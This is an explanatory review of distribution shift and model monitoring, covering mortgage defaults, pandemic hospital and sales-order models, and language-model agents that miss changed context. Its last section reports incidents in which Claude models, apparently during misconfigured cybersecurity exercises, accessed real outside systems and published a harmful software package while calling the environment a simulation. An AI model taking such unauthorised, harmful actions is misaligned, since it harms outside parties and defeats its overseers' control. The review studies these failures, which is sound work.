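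A monitor with a fixed threshold might not have detected these changes. The share of loans with little documentation changed by 0.205 and the share of fixed-rate loans by 0.24, both below Google Cloud's default threshold of 0.3. The yearly averages for purchase loans first differed from 2005 by more than 0.3 in 2008, when fixed-rate loans reached 96% and conventional loans without mortgage insurance fell from 71% to 37%. By then lenders had made the 2007 loans, the worst of the period.

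A lower threshold would have raised an alarm earlier, but the alarm would have been unclear because some inputs suggested more risk and others less. Subprime borrowers had higher ratios and fewer documents, but also better credit scores. The default models used all these fields and still predicted far too few defaults.

### Brazilian credit records in 2020

The pandemic was another sudden change for lenders, but it did not follow a long credit boom. Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to the Brazilian credit data and found that the total shift diverged from the shift in inputs for outcomes after March 2020, so the relation between borrowers' data and repayment had changed.

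They conjecture that relief measures were the cause but did not test this. The KL divergence cannot confirm or rule it out, because it does not measure whether similar borrowers defaulted more or less often. Job losses should have raised defaults, and relief should have prevented or postponed them. Comparing default rates for similar borrowers before and after March would at least show which effect was stronger.

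If relief was the cause, the change may be only in the lender's records, because a payment holiday can change what a lender records without changing whether the borrower eventually repays. DetectShift would report a change in P(Y|X) whether or not eventual repayment changed, because it uses the recorded outcome as Y.

### When a recorded default may not be one

US mortgage data from the pandemic have this problem. The CARES Act of March 2020 let borrowers with federally backed mortgages who reported a pandemic-related hardship postpone payments for up to 180 days, and then ask for up to 180 more. This is called *forbearance*, and the borrower still owes the debt. Someone who used it for three months could be 90 days behind the original schedule, which is the usual definition of default, without having broken any agreement. The Act also generally required lenders to keep reporting such an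 account to credit bureaus as current if it had been current before the relief.

Two records of the same loan can differ. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 borrowers and its model predicts that 20 will default. In the crisis, 10 stop paying without any arrangement. Another 80 postpone payments for six months, after which 65 resume paying and 15 cannot.

| How the record treats postponed payments | Recorded defaults |
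|---|---|
| As missed payments | 90 |
| As current until the pause ends | 10 during the pause |
| By whether the borrower can resume paying | 25, but only after the pause |

By the first count, the model missed most of the defaults, and by the second it predicted twice as many as occurred. By the third, which is closest to what the lender wants to know, it predicted only slightly too few. Retraining on the first record would make the model refuse people who could repay, and retraining on the second would make it rate borrowers as safer in a crisis.

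Tan (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, which uses loan records from Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders. The study counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls at least 90 days behind in the loan's second or third year. The default rate was 1.3% for loans from 2004, 9.8% for those from 2007 and 0.4% for those from 2010. For loans from 2020 and 2021, Tan warned before fitting any model that forbearance had distorted the labels. Default rates for those two years are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones, even though the definition is the same.

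The distortion also weakens conclusions about models. Using economic series to adjust how the model weighed payment histories improved its ranking of borrowers in both crises, but the gain in Fannie Mae's pandemic data was only a quarter to a third of the gain in the mortgage crisis. The pandemic may have been a different kind of shock, or the labels may have been too unreliable to show the full benefit. Forbearance could also have affected the inputs, since they include each loan's payment record during its first year.

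Even without forbearance, a label depends on what researchers choose to count. In Tan's data for 2007 to 2009, 33% of borrowers paid off their loans early, often a sign of refinancing, and the study counted almost all of them as non-defaults. Leaving out the borrowers who paid early raises the default rate from about 4.3% to 6.4%. If refinancing becomes easier or harder, the recorded default rate can change even if the borrowers who keep their loans are as reliable as before.

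A lender can limit the damage by recording forbearance as a separate status and checking later whether payments resume. This makes the recorded outcome more reliable, but it can lengthen the wait by up to a year, while the lender still has to decide on new applications.

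## Hospital data and business orders in the pandemic

The inputs to hospital models plainly changed in the spring of 2020, whereas mortgage applications from 2006 and 2007 had looked much alike. Hospitals postponed planned operations, many people stayed away, and others arrived with a disease that no existing model had been trained to recognise. Hospital records let researchers check whether an alarm about changed inputs meant that a model had become worse.

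### The first wave on chest X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. For each image, a neural network estimated the probabilities of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or lung opacity (a hazy patch).

For each image, their main monitor combined 512 numbers from a second network, which compresses X-rays, with the 14 probabilities. Both are computed from the image alone, so this is an input monitor. A statistical test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one. When the pandemic left too few images, the researchers widened the period until they had enough.

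The monitor detected the start of the first wave and later its end, with a delay. Meanwhile, the model's average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) hardly changed. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with a finding gets a higher score than a random patient without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

Hazy patches in both lungs, uncommon before March 2020, quickly became frequent, while fewer people came in with other illnesses. The monitor returns a single p-value, so the alarm could not show which of these changes had caused it.

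### How many images an alarm needs

Kore and colleagues measured the monitor's sensitivity by replacing an increasing share of the newer batch with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images per batch, the p-value fell below 0.05 only once they had replaced 40%, and with 500 images it never fell below 0.1.

That is a large change to miss, because if half the patients are normally men, replacing 40% of a batch with men raises their share to 70%. Counting the men and women in the hospital's records would detect much smaller changes. With 4,000 patients per batch, a rise from 50% to 52.5% exceeds two standard errors. The monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

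Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays may take a large radiology department days and a small one months. The first wave set off the alarm with only 500 images per batch, so it must have changed the monitor's summaries much more than a surplus of male patients did. A milder outbreak might not have changed them as much.

Detecting a shift can also depend on the length of the comparison period. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, using records of 143,049 patients. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but 14-day windows revealed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. Updating the model after alarms improved its predictions during the pandemic. However, the alarms did not distinguish input change from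 concept shift, because the monitor could not show whether similar patients had become more likely to die.

### Why a steady average can hide a failure

The AUROC in Mississauga may have stayed steady because the model coped well with the first wave, or because the measure could not detect the failure, since none of the 14 findings was Covid-19.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* classes the arrival of a new disease as a concept shift. A pattern that used to indicate bacterial pneumonia may now indicate Covid-19, and an evaluation that uses the old list of diseases cannot record the difference. If a Covid patient's X-ray shows hazy patches and the radiologist's report mentions them, the evaluation counts the model's prediction of "lung opacity" as correct. A hospital that uses the model to decide who needs isolation may still put that infectious patient in a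 shared room.

Averaging can also hide a failure on a listed finding. If all 14 findings have an AUROC of 0.85 and pneumonia's drops to 0.71, the average falls by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings moved more but were noisy.

The labels were also a weak point because software extracted them from the radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make such labels less accurate, which could hide a real change in performance.

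They therefore recommend re-examining the evaluation itself when an alarm goes off. In a simplified version of their example, a hospital checks the model on 90 men and 10 women each month because that is its usual mix of patients. The model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the measured error rate is 9.2%. If the mix reverses to 10 men and 90 women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the rate measured on the fixed sample stays at 9.2%. An input monitor could show that the sample no longer represents the patients.

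Kore and colleagues use "data drift" for every kind of shift and did not test whether similar images now had different diagnoses. Their study therefore does not distinguish input change from concept shift.

### Eight predictions from one company's orders

In *SALT*, Klein, Biehl and colleagues (2025) published about 500,000 sales orders that one company recorded from 2018 to 2020. The models trained on these orders fill in missing fields of the order form, such as the payment terms or the shipping warehouse, rather than predicting late deliveries.

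In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used these orders to test *prediction sets*. The model gives a list of answers, instead of just one, that should contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. It adds answers from the most likely down, as long as their total probability stays within a threshold. If the model gives 60% to "pay in 30 days", 25% to "pay in 60 days" and 10% to "pay in advance", then with a threshold of 0.9, the list contains the first two. The threshold is set using orders with known answers, so that 90% of their lists contain the right one. This share is called *coverage*, and it should also be 90% for new orders if they come from the same distribution as the orders used to set the threshold.

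Lee trained models on orders from before February 2020, set the thresholds on orders from February to July, and tested the models on later ones. The main results are averages over 50 models per field, built with a decision-tree method called LightGBM. The last column gives the loss for a single model built with a related method, CatBoost:

| Field to fill in | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Points lost | Points lost with CatBoost |
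|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | −5.3 (a gain) |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 1.1 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 14.5 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | −0.4 (a gain) |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | −1.5 (a gain) |
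| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Three standard detectors found a shift in the inputs for all eight fields, but the rank correlation between their readings and lost coverage was at most 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Eight fields are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a weak one is to be expected. The models for payment terms and sales office use the same order data, so no reading of those data alone could explain why one lost 77.1 points of coverage and the other 0.1.

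The detectors' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because for one of them, the population stability index, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, although the customary threshold is 0.1.

An alarm based on the models' uncertainty would have been misleading, because predictions for the three fields with the largest losses became more confident as coverage fell sharply.

### Order numbers that do not come back

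The order's identification number was the model's most important input for predicting shipping condition and sales group. Only about 2% of all the numbers in the combined training and test data appeared in both sets. A detector can easily flag new order numbers, as it could flag the move to website orders in the earlier example, but new numbers are not evidence that anything else about the orders has changed. A model that links a range of numbers to a sales group has learned which group was busy at the time, and that link goes out of date even without a pandemic.

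The order numbers can't be the whole explanation, though. Lee repeated the test with models trained on 2018 data and tested on the second half of 2019, and coverage fell by at most 2 points for any field. The difference in 2020 could have been the pandemic, but it could also have been a reorganisation within the company. Klein and colleagues warn that categories such as sales groups change over time. Comparing one calm year with one bad year at a single company can't show which cause was responsible.

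The timing makes the pandemic's role even harder to judge. The thresholds came from orders placed between February and July 2020, after the pandemic had begun, so the losses compare its early months with later ones and do not measure the initial shock.

The CatBoost results are the best evidence against a wholesale change in meaning. If similar orders now had quite different payment terms or shipping conditions, CatBoost should have lost coverage on those fields too, but it lost almost none. Klein and colleagues also tested models on orders from the second half of 2020. LightGBM did worse than always guessing the most common entry for payment terms and sales group, while XGBoost, another tree method, did much better. Much of the drop in performance seems to depend on the choice of model.

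Part of the fall in coverage may come from the scoring rule. For shipping condition, the share of correct top guesses rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6. If a list always includes the top guess, it must be right at least as often as that guess. Perhaps the models were seldom right in either period, or perhaps some lists left out the top guess. Under the rule described above, a list leaves out the top guess when the model gives that guess a probability above the threshold, so a confident right answer can count as a miss.

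Lee made a rough attempt to separate covariate shift from concept shift and classed payment terms and sales group as mainly covariate shift. The method relied on changes in accuracy and in the frequency of outcomes, neither of which measures P(Y|X), so the study does not reliably separate the two kinds of shift.

A model's dependence on a single field predicted its loss of coverage much better than the detectors did. Lee used Shapley values to calculate the top field's share of total importance, and this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with lost coverage. Sales office was an exception, since its top field had a 43% share but it lost almost no coverage. The relation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks. Still, checking before deployment whether a model relies on an order number takes little effort, and it could have exposed two of the three worst cases.

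### Insurance claims for care that people postponed

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) examined many medical outcomes using claims from patients mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Each of their 1,010 tasks was to predict one outcome in one year between 2015 and 2020. For each task, they trained one model on data from the year before and another on data from that year, then tested both on that year. They called a task unstable if the newer model was clearly better.

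Of the 98 unstable tasks, 62 were in 2020. In 93% of all tasks, the older model was clearly worse for at least one group of patients, though the averages again hid much of this.

Comparing two models on the same data can reveal a loss that an ordinary performance chart would not show. The colonoscopy model trained on 2019 data had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, so a chart would have shown an improvement. But a model trained on 2020 data did much better on the 2020 data, so the old model was performing well below what was achievable.

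The inputs changed a great deal. Between April and December 2020, 781 input features became either more common or less common than in the same months of 2019. Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell, and telemedicine grew. Claims for diabetes became rarer while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, increased. Ji and colleagues infer that about as many people had chronic illnesses as before, but fewer went to routine appointments.

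They call this a *domain shift*, meaning that the same illnesses leave different traces in the records. For a model that receives only the records, it can also be a concept shift. Suppose 100 of 1,000 insured people have diabetes, and 90 of them normally file a claim for it in a given period. The 910 people without a claim include 10 with diabetes, or 1.1%. If only 60 file a claim during the pandemic, the 940 people without one include 40 with diabetes, or 4.3%. People without a claim are now almost four times as likely to have diabetes. An input monitor would detect the drop in claims, but its operator might conclude that diabetes had become rarer.

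Ji and colleagues use case studies to distinguish types of shift. They propose domain shift as a shared cause of the 62 unstable tasks in 2020 but do not measure how much of each loss came from it. Their clearest examples of a changed P(Y|X) come from other years. In 2019, for instance, the share of heart-failure patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8% because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had stopped paying for these consultations.

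### Predicting deaths after surgery

At a university hospital in Munich, the pandemic's apparent effect on models depended on the performance measure. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) tested models that predicted deaths after surgery from information available beforehand. In the first wave, in April and May 2020, the AUROC of the XGBoost model fell from 0.951 to 0.914, while its precision-recall area nearly halved, from 0.144 to 0.074.

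Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. The precision-recall area summarises the trade-off between them across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.01 here, because about 1% of patients died.

When deaths are this rare, a slightly worse ranking can produce many more false alarms. At one fixed threshold, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. Among the 2,229 survivors of the first wave, that is about 236 false alarms, compared with 163 at the old rate. The model flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died, so recall at this threshold was no worse than before.

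The same group later tested 269 models of several types. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average precision-recall area from 0.22 to 0.07. Giving older data less weight, training only on the latest six months and rescaling the inputs all failed to prevent the decline.

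This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because all 269 were tested on the same 22 deaths. Moving one death from far down the risk ranking to the top adds roughly 1/22, or 0.045, to the area under the precision-recall curve. Three or four patients could therefore account for most of the drop.

A change in the death rate does not explain it, because the rate stayed at about 1%. In other settings, how often the outcome occurs can be the main influence on the measure. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) studied hospital admissions from an emergency department. According to Andonov and colleagues, AUROC fell there, but the precision-recall area rose because the hospital admitted a larger share of patients.

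The inputs in Munich did change. Patients were older and sicker, and emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases. But some differences began before the pandemic. The share of patients without a result for one blood-clotting test was 24.2% in 2014 to 2019, 13.5% in January to March 2020 and 12.6% in the first wave. An alarm that compared new data with the 2014 to 2019 data would have mixed ordinary changes in record-keeping with the effects of the crisis.

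Kagerbauer and colleagues think covariate shift was the most likely cause. They also see a sign of concept shift, because the models that performed best before the pandemic relied on different inputs from those that performed best during it. There were so few deaths, however, that this difference could be due to chance. The study does not measure the two kinds of shift separately.

Retraining after an alarm did not clearly help. From June to September 2020, the original XGBoost model's area under the precision-recall curve recovered to 0.150, while a version retrained with first-wave data reached only 0.052. By the second wave, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.177 and 0.174. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, but the comparison is weak support for that advice because first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data.

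### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, distinguish three properties of a shift that are easy to confuse when a monitor raises an alarm. A shift is *detectable* if it changes what the monitor measures by more than chance would explain. It is *task-relevant* if it changes information that affects the model's outputs, and *harmful* if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

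They first created a detectable shift that had no effect on the outputs. In the two chest X-ray networks they tested, the last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of 1,024 internal numbers. Some changes to these numbers cancel out. For example, if two numbers have equal weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. The researchers made changes of this kind that left all 18 outputs the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

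The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring or brightening them. The monitor of the internal numbers detected 97% of these shifts, and the monitor of the outputs detected 52%. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the internal numbers (measured by squared size) had no effect on the five outputs they analysed.

The best predictor of harm depended on the measure of harm. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The average movement of the output probabilities predicted the increase in this score with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average increase. Readings of the internal numbers did no better than that guess. However, these readings best predicted losses of AUROC, for which the average movement of the probabilities did worse than guessing.

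The alterations were artificial, and both networks missed the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance. Two more networks of different designs met a lower standard and gave the same result for changes that cancel out.

Blurring an X-ray does not change what is wrong with the patient, so every shift in this experiment changed the inputs but not the diagnosis. A pure concept shift changes which diagnosis fits a given input while the inputs as a whole look the same, so it can be harmful without being detectable from them.

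The distinction also affects what to do after an alarm. Badea and colleagues advise that if the internal numbers have changed but the outputs have not, the hospital should first check possible causes such as scanner settings and image processing. It would need further evidence, such as checked outcomes, before withdrawing the model.

| Study | Did the inputs move? | Did performance fall? |
|---|---|---|
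| Kore and colleagues: chest X-rays | Yes; the monitor detected the first wave with a delay | Average AUROC hardly moved, but Covid-19 was not among the labels |
| Subasri and colleagues: deaths in hospital | Yes in April 2020, but not over the pandemic period as a whole | Probably; updating after alarms improved predictions |
| Lee: sales orders | Yes, for all eight fields | Coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 points |
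| Ji and colleagues: insurance claims | Yes; 781 features became more or less common | In 62 tasks in 2020, the old model was clearly worse than a new one |
| Kagerbauer and colleagues: deaths after surgery | Yes; patients were older and sicker | AUROC fell slightly and the precision-recall area by about two-thirds, based on 22 deaths |
| Badea and colleagues: altered X-rays | Yes, by design | It depended on the alteration and the measure |

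## Language models and agents that receive ordinary-looking requests

The hospital and sales models had a fixed list of inputs, and people decided what to do with their predictions. A *language model* takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model with access to software tools, so it can search the web, query a database, send an email or release goods from a warehouse. It can add to its own inputs during a task and do damage before anyone reads its answer.

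### One email on two different days

Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles requests from regular customers. A chain of nail salons sends its usual monthly request for 200 boxes of disposable gloves. The agent has always released them. This month the port is closed, the warehouse has 300 boxes left, and a hospital needs 250.

| Where the agent looks | What it learns |
|---|---|
| The email | A known customer wants the usual 200 boxes today |
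| Stock records | 300 boxes are left, and the next shipment has no arrival date |
| Order records | A hospital placed an urgent order for 250 boxes this morning |
| News | The port is closed, and hospitals in the region are short of gloves |
| A reply from the salons, if the agent asks | They could wait two weeks |
| Nowhere | A second hospital will run out on Friday but has not ordered yet; the wholesaler's managers have not decided who comes first |

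The email reads like last month's, so a monitor of incoming email has nothing to detect. The hidden context and the consequences of a wrong release have changed, but the rule that applies to the email and order records together is still not to release goods that an urgent order needs. When the agent reads the records, the concept shift appears as an unusual input, which the agent can recognise.

A fixed classifier cannot do this. The agent can, but it must first decide whether to look. If it decides from the email alone, it has the same limit as an input monitor and looks as often during the shortage as on any other day. It needs another reason to look, such as a standing rule to check before every large release.

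Even then, the records must contain the conflict, and the agent must act on it:

P(catches the conflict) = P(looks) × P(records show it) × P(acts on it)

With invented figures of 5%, 80% and 90%, the agent catches 3.6% of such conflicts. If it always looks, it catches 72%. Most of the conflicts it still misses are ones that no query would reveal, like the second hospital's.

### Whether agents look

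Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, ran an experiment close to the glove case, using agents in simulated office software. In one task, an agent booking a clinic appointment opened a page that gave the location of a session, and the software then changed the location without notice. The agent could have found the new location by reopening the page. In another task, the limit on an insurance policy changed after the agent had read it. If a customer claims 900 euros, the deductible is 100 and the limit has dropped from 1,000 to 500, the right payment is 500 euros, but an agent that relies on the old limit approves 800.

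The researchers varied what the agent saw just before its final decision:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

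In the clinic, Opus 5 almost always booked correctly once it had the new location in front of it, so its problem was getting that information. A reminder hardly helped. With insurance claims, the same model went back to the policy unprompted. The instructions may explain the difference, because the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions had no equivalent. If so, an operator can use a few words to give the model a reason to check when the request doesn't provide one. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the numbers are small. A model with a true success rate of 17% would still fail all 16 clinic tasks about one time in twenty. The Sonnet result was also no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests in the paper. Because the value changed in every condition in the table, the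 experiment cannot show how much of the failure came from the change itself.

Many agents skip checks even when a task plainly calls for them. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 656 cases in which an agent might issue a refund, update a record or take a similar action. In some cases, the model only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In others, it had to gather the evidence itself and then take exactly one correct action. Claude Opus 5 with its developer's own agent software scored 97.7% on the first kind and 60.3% on the second. GPT-5.6 scored 96.5% and 52.7%, and GLM-5.2 scored 97.7% and 32.1%. Agents often stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had the evidence, but once they had it they usually carried out a single action correctly. A correct refund counts as a failure if the agent never confirmed that the customer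 was entitled to it, so these scores do not measure harm. They do suggest that an agent might respond to the nail salons' email by releasing the gloves without checking, which is harmless in most months.

*ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two agent benchmarks. In 8 failures on one and 11 on the other, the agent had acted without getting information it needed. For example, some agents found the right document but assumed its contents instead of opening it. According to the paper, an agent treats checking as optional when it is confident enough about what it will find. Agents are probably most confident about what to expect from regular customers.

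An agent may need to repeat a lookup because time has passed. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which a user asked again about something the agent had already looked up. They varied the gap before the last question and asked people whether the agent should repeat the lookup or answer directly. A stock price needs another lookup after minutes, while a published regulation may not need one for months. Without timestamps, the models agreed with people about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% on the measure used. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Newer agents may do better, since the models tested are more than a year old and training on such examples showed promise.

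Chatbots that can search the web face the same decision. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. Two days later, the *Columbia Journalism Review* put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search, because the underlying model is unlikely to have been retrained in two days. Searching every time would cost money and slow down answers, so companies let software decide. News coverage had also grown, which may have made the question easier the second time. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that the chatbots from Anthropic and Google got the story right in Wired's test.

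The question about Maduro described an extraordinary event and so contained a reason to search. The email about gloves does not.

### Information that agents have but do not use

A model may have information that the world has changed and still answer as if it had not. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and Bình Dương province became part of Ho Chi Minh City. A question about which province a village there belongs to is worded the same as before the merger, but the correct answer has changed.

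Phan and Nguyen (2026) put such questions to 67 language models in *ViAdminShift*. At least 20 showed knowledge of the reform by naming the new province for at least half of 80 addresses when the question mentioned the reform. When the question did not mention it, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 41 of 80. Adding "as of" and a post-reform date to the question raised the share to as much as 100% for some models.

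The position of the date made a difference. Operators often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. In a follow-up with step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models with the date there still gave only the old province in at least 68% of answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These are single runs on 80 addresses, and Phan and Nguyen designed the follow-up after seeing earlier results. But the change in provinces was real, and it is as close to a pure concept shift as a question can test.

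Information in a conversation can also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg, so an assistant should no longer suggest a cycling route. The best existing model tested gave a suitable answer to 55.2% of questions. Models often found the newer remark but failed to apply it, or accepted an outdated assumption in the user's request. An email that asks for "the usual" gloves contains the same kind of assumption, that this month is like the others.

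A narrow task can also lead a model to omit important information. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models written radiology cases that mentioned both a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models reported the second finding nearly every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. One flagship model in a wider group of seven resisted the effect. In a test of 24 scenarios, a separate model given an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. An agent instructed to process releases could likewise read the hospital's order and never mention it.

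For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. On one benchmark, agents in over 90% of attempts read the documentation for a command that would return the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. The researchers conclude that agents fetch the information they expect and seldom revise their plans when they find something else. A more charitable reading is that a model may avoid a ready-made solution because using it looks like cheating. Acting on a note about an urgent hospital order would not look like cheating.

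Agents cope better when a change stops them from completing an action. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered software environments so that a method that used to work would fail, for instance by making a folder read-only. Across seven models, average success on one set of tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Describing the change in the instructions recovered about 72% of the loss. Agents sometimes noticed the change without adapting to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok in 47.1%.

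Singh and colleagues also found that training can help. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary tasks solved 11.1% of the altered ones. When half of its training tasks were altered, it solved 27.6% to 29.5%, depending on how the researchers chose the altered tasks. These agents had error messages to learn from, whereas when the glove agent releases the boxes, the warehouse system confirms that everything went well.

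### Skills that carry over and goals that do not

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Better information would not help such an agent, because it has learned the wrong goal.

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple research video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still skilfully reached the end of each level but generally ignored the coin. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had always earned the same reward, so nothing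 had favoured the second goal over the first.

Measuring only how often the agent collected the coin would have hidden much of the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its path, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

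The altered levels had the same character, obstacles and coin as before, and new layouts were routine because software generates each level separately. But in every level the agent had seen before, the coin was at the end, and now it was in the middle. A monitor that recorded the coin's position would have raised an alarm at once, but one that checked only for unfamiliar objects would have missed the change. The reward rule had not changed, since the coin still earned the reward and the right-hand wall never had. CoinRun is therefore an example of covariate shift, and it does not show that goals fail when inputs look normal.

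Modest variety in training was enough to fix this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level. A designer can add this variety only after thinking of the two goals that might require different actions.

For the glove agent, the two goals could be "give regular customers what they ask for" and "send stock where it does the most good". In normal months, both goals lead to the same releases. A wrong release in the crisis could mean that the agent had learned the first goal, or that it did not know about the hospital. An operator can test which explanation is right by showing the agent the hospital's order. If the agent then holds the gloves back, it had lacked information, but if it still releases them, its goal or its instructions are at fault. Opus 5 made 15 of 16 clinic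 bookings correctly when the new location was displayed, which suggests that missing information was the problem in that case.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, several models had the relevant information but continued anyway. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises. Claude was given a fictional scenario and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

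In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation.

Anthropic showed each response that Mythos 5 had received from the systems around it to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the preceding events. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence that way for about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%. (To interpret the 79%, one would also want to know how often the copies call the output of a genuine simulation real.)

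The company also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real system, added just before the decision to publish the package, raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

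Other Claude models made different mistakes. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided the internet was a replica, and later stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included that company.

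The assessment corrected one from July, in which Anthropic had written that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements, and it describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. The evidence is limited because other language models graded most of the results, the wording of questions affected the answers, and replays cannot fully reproduce the original situation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

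These incidents are a partial example of an ordinary-looking request in changed circumstances. The opening instructions would have been the same in a properly isolated exercise, where the same actions would have harmed nobody, so a monitor that read only those instructions could not have told the two situations apart. But the later inputs contained plenty of evidence of the difference, and the models discounted it.

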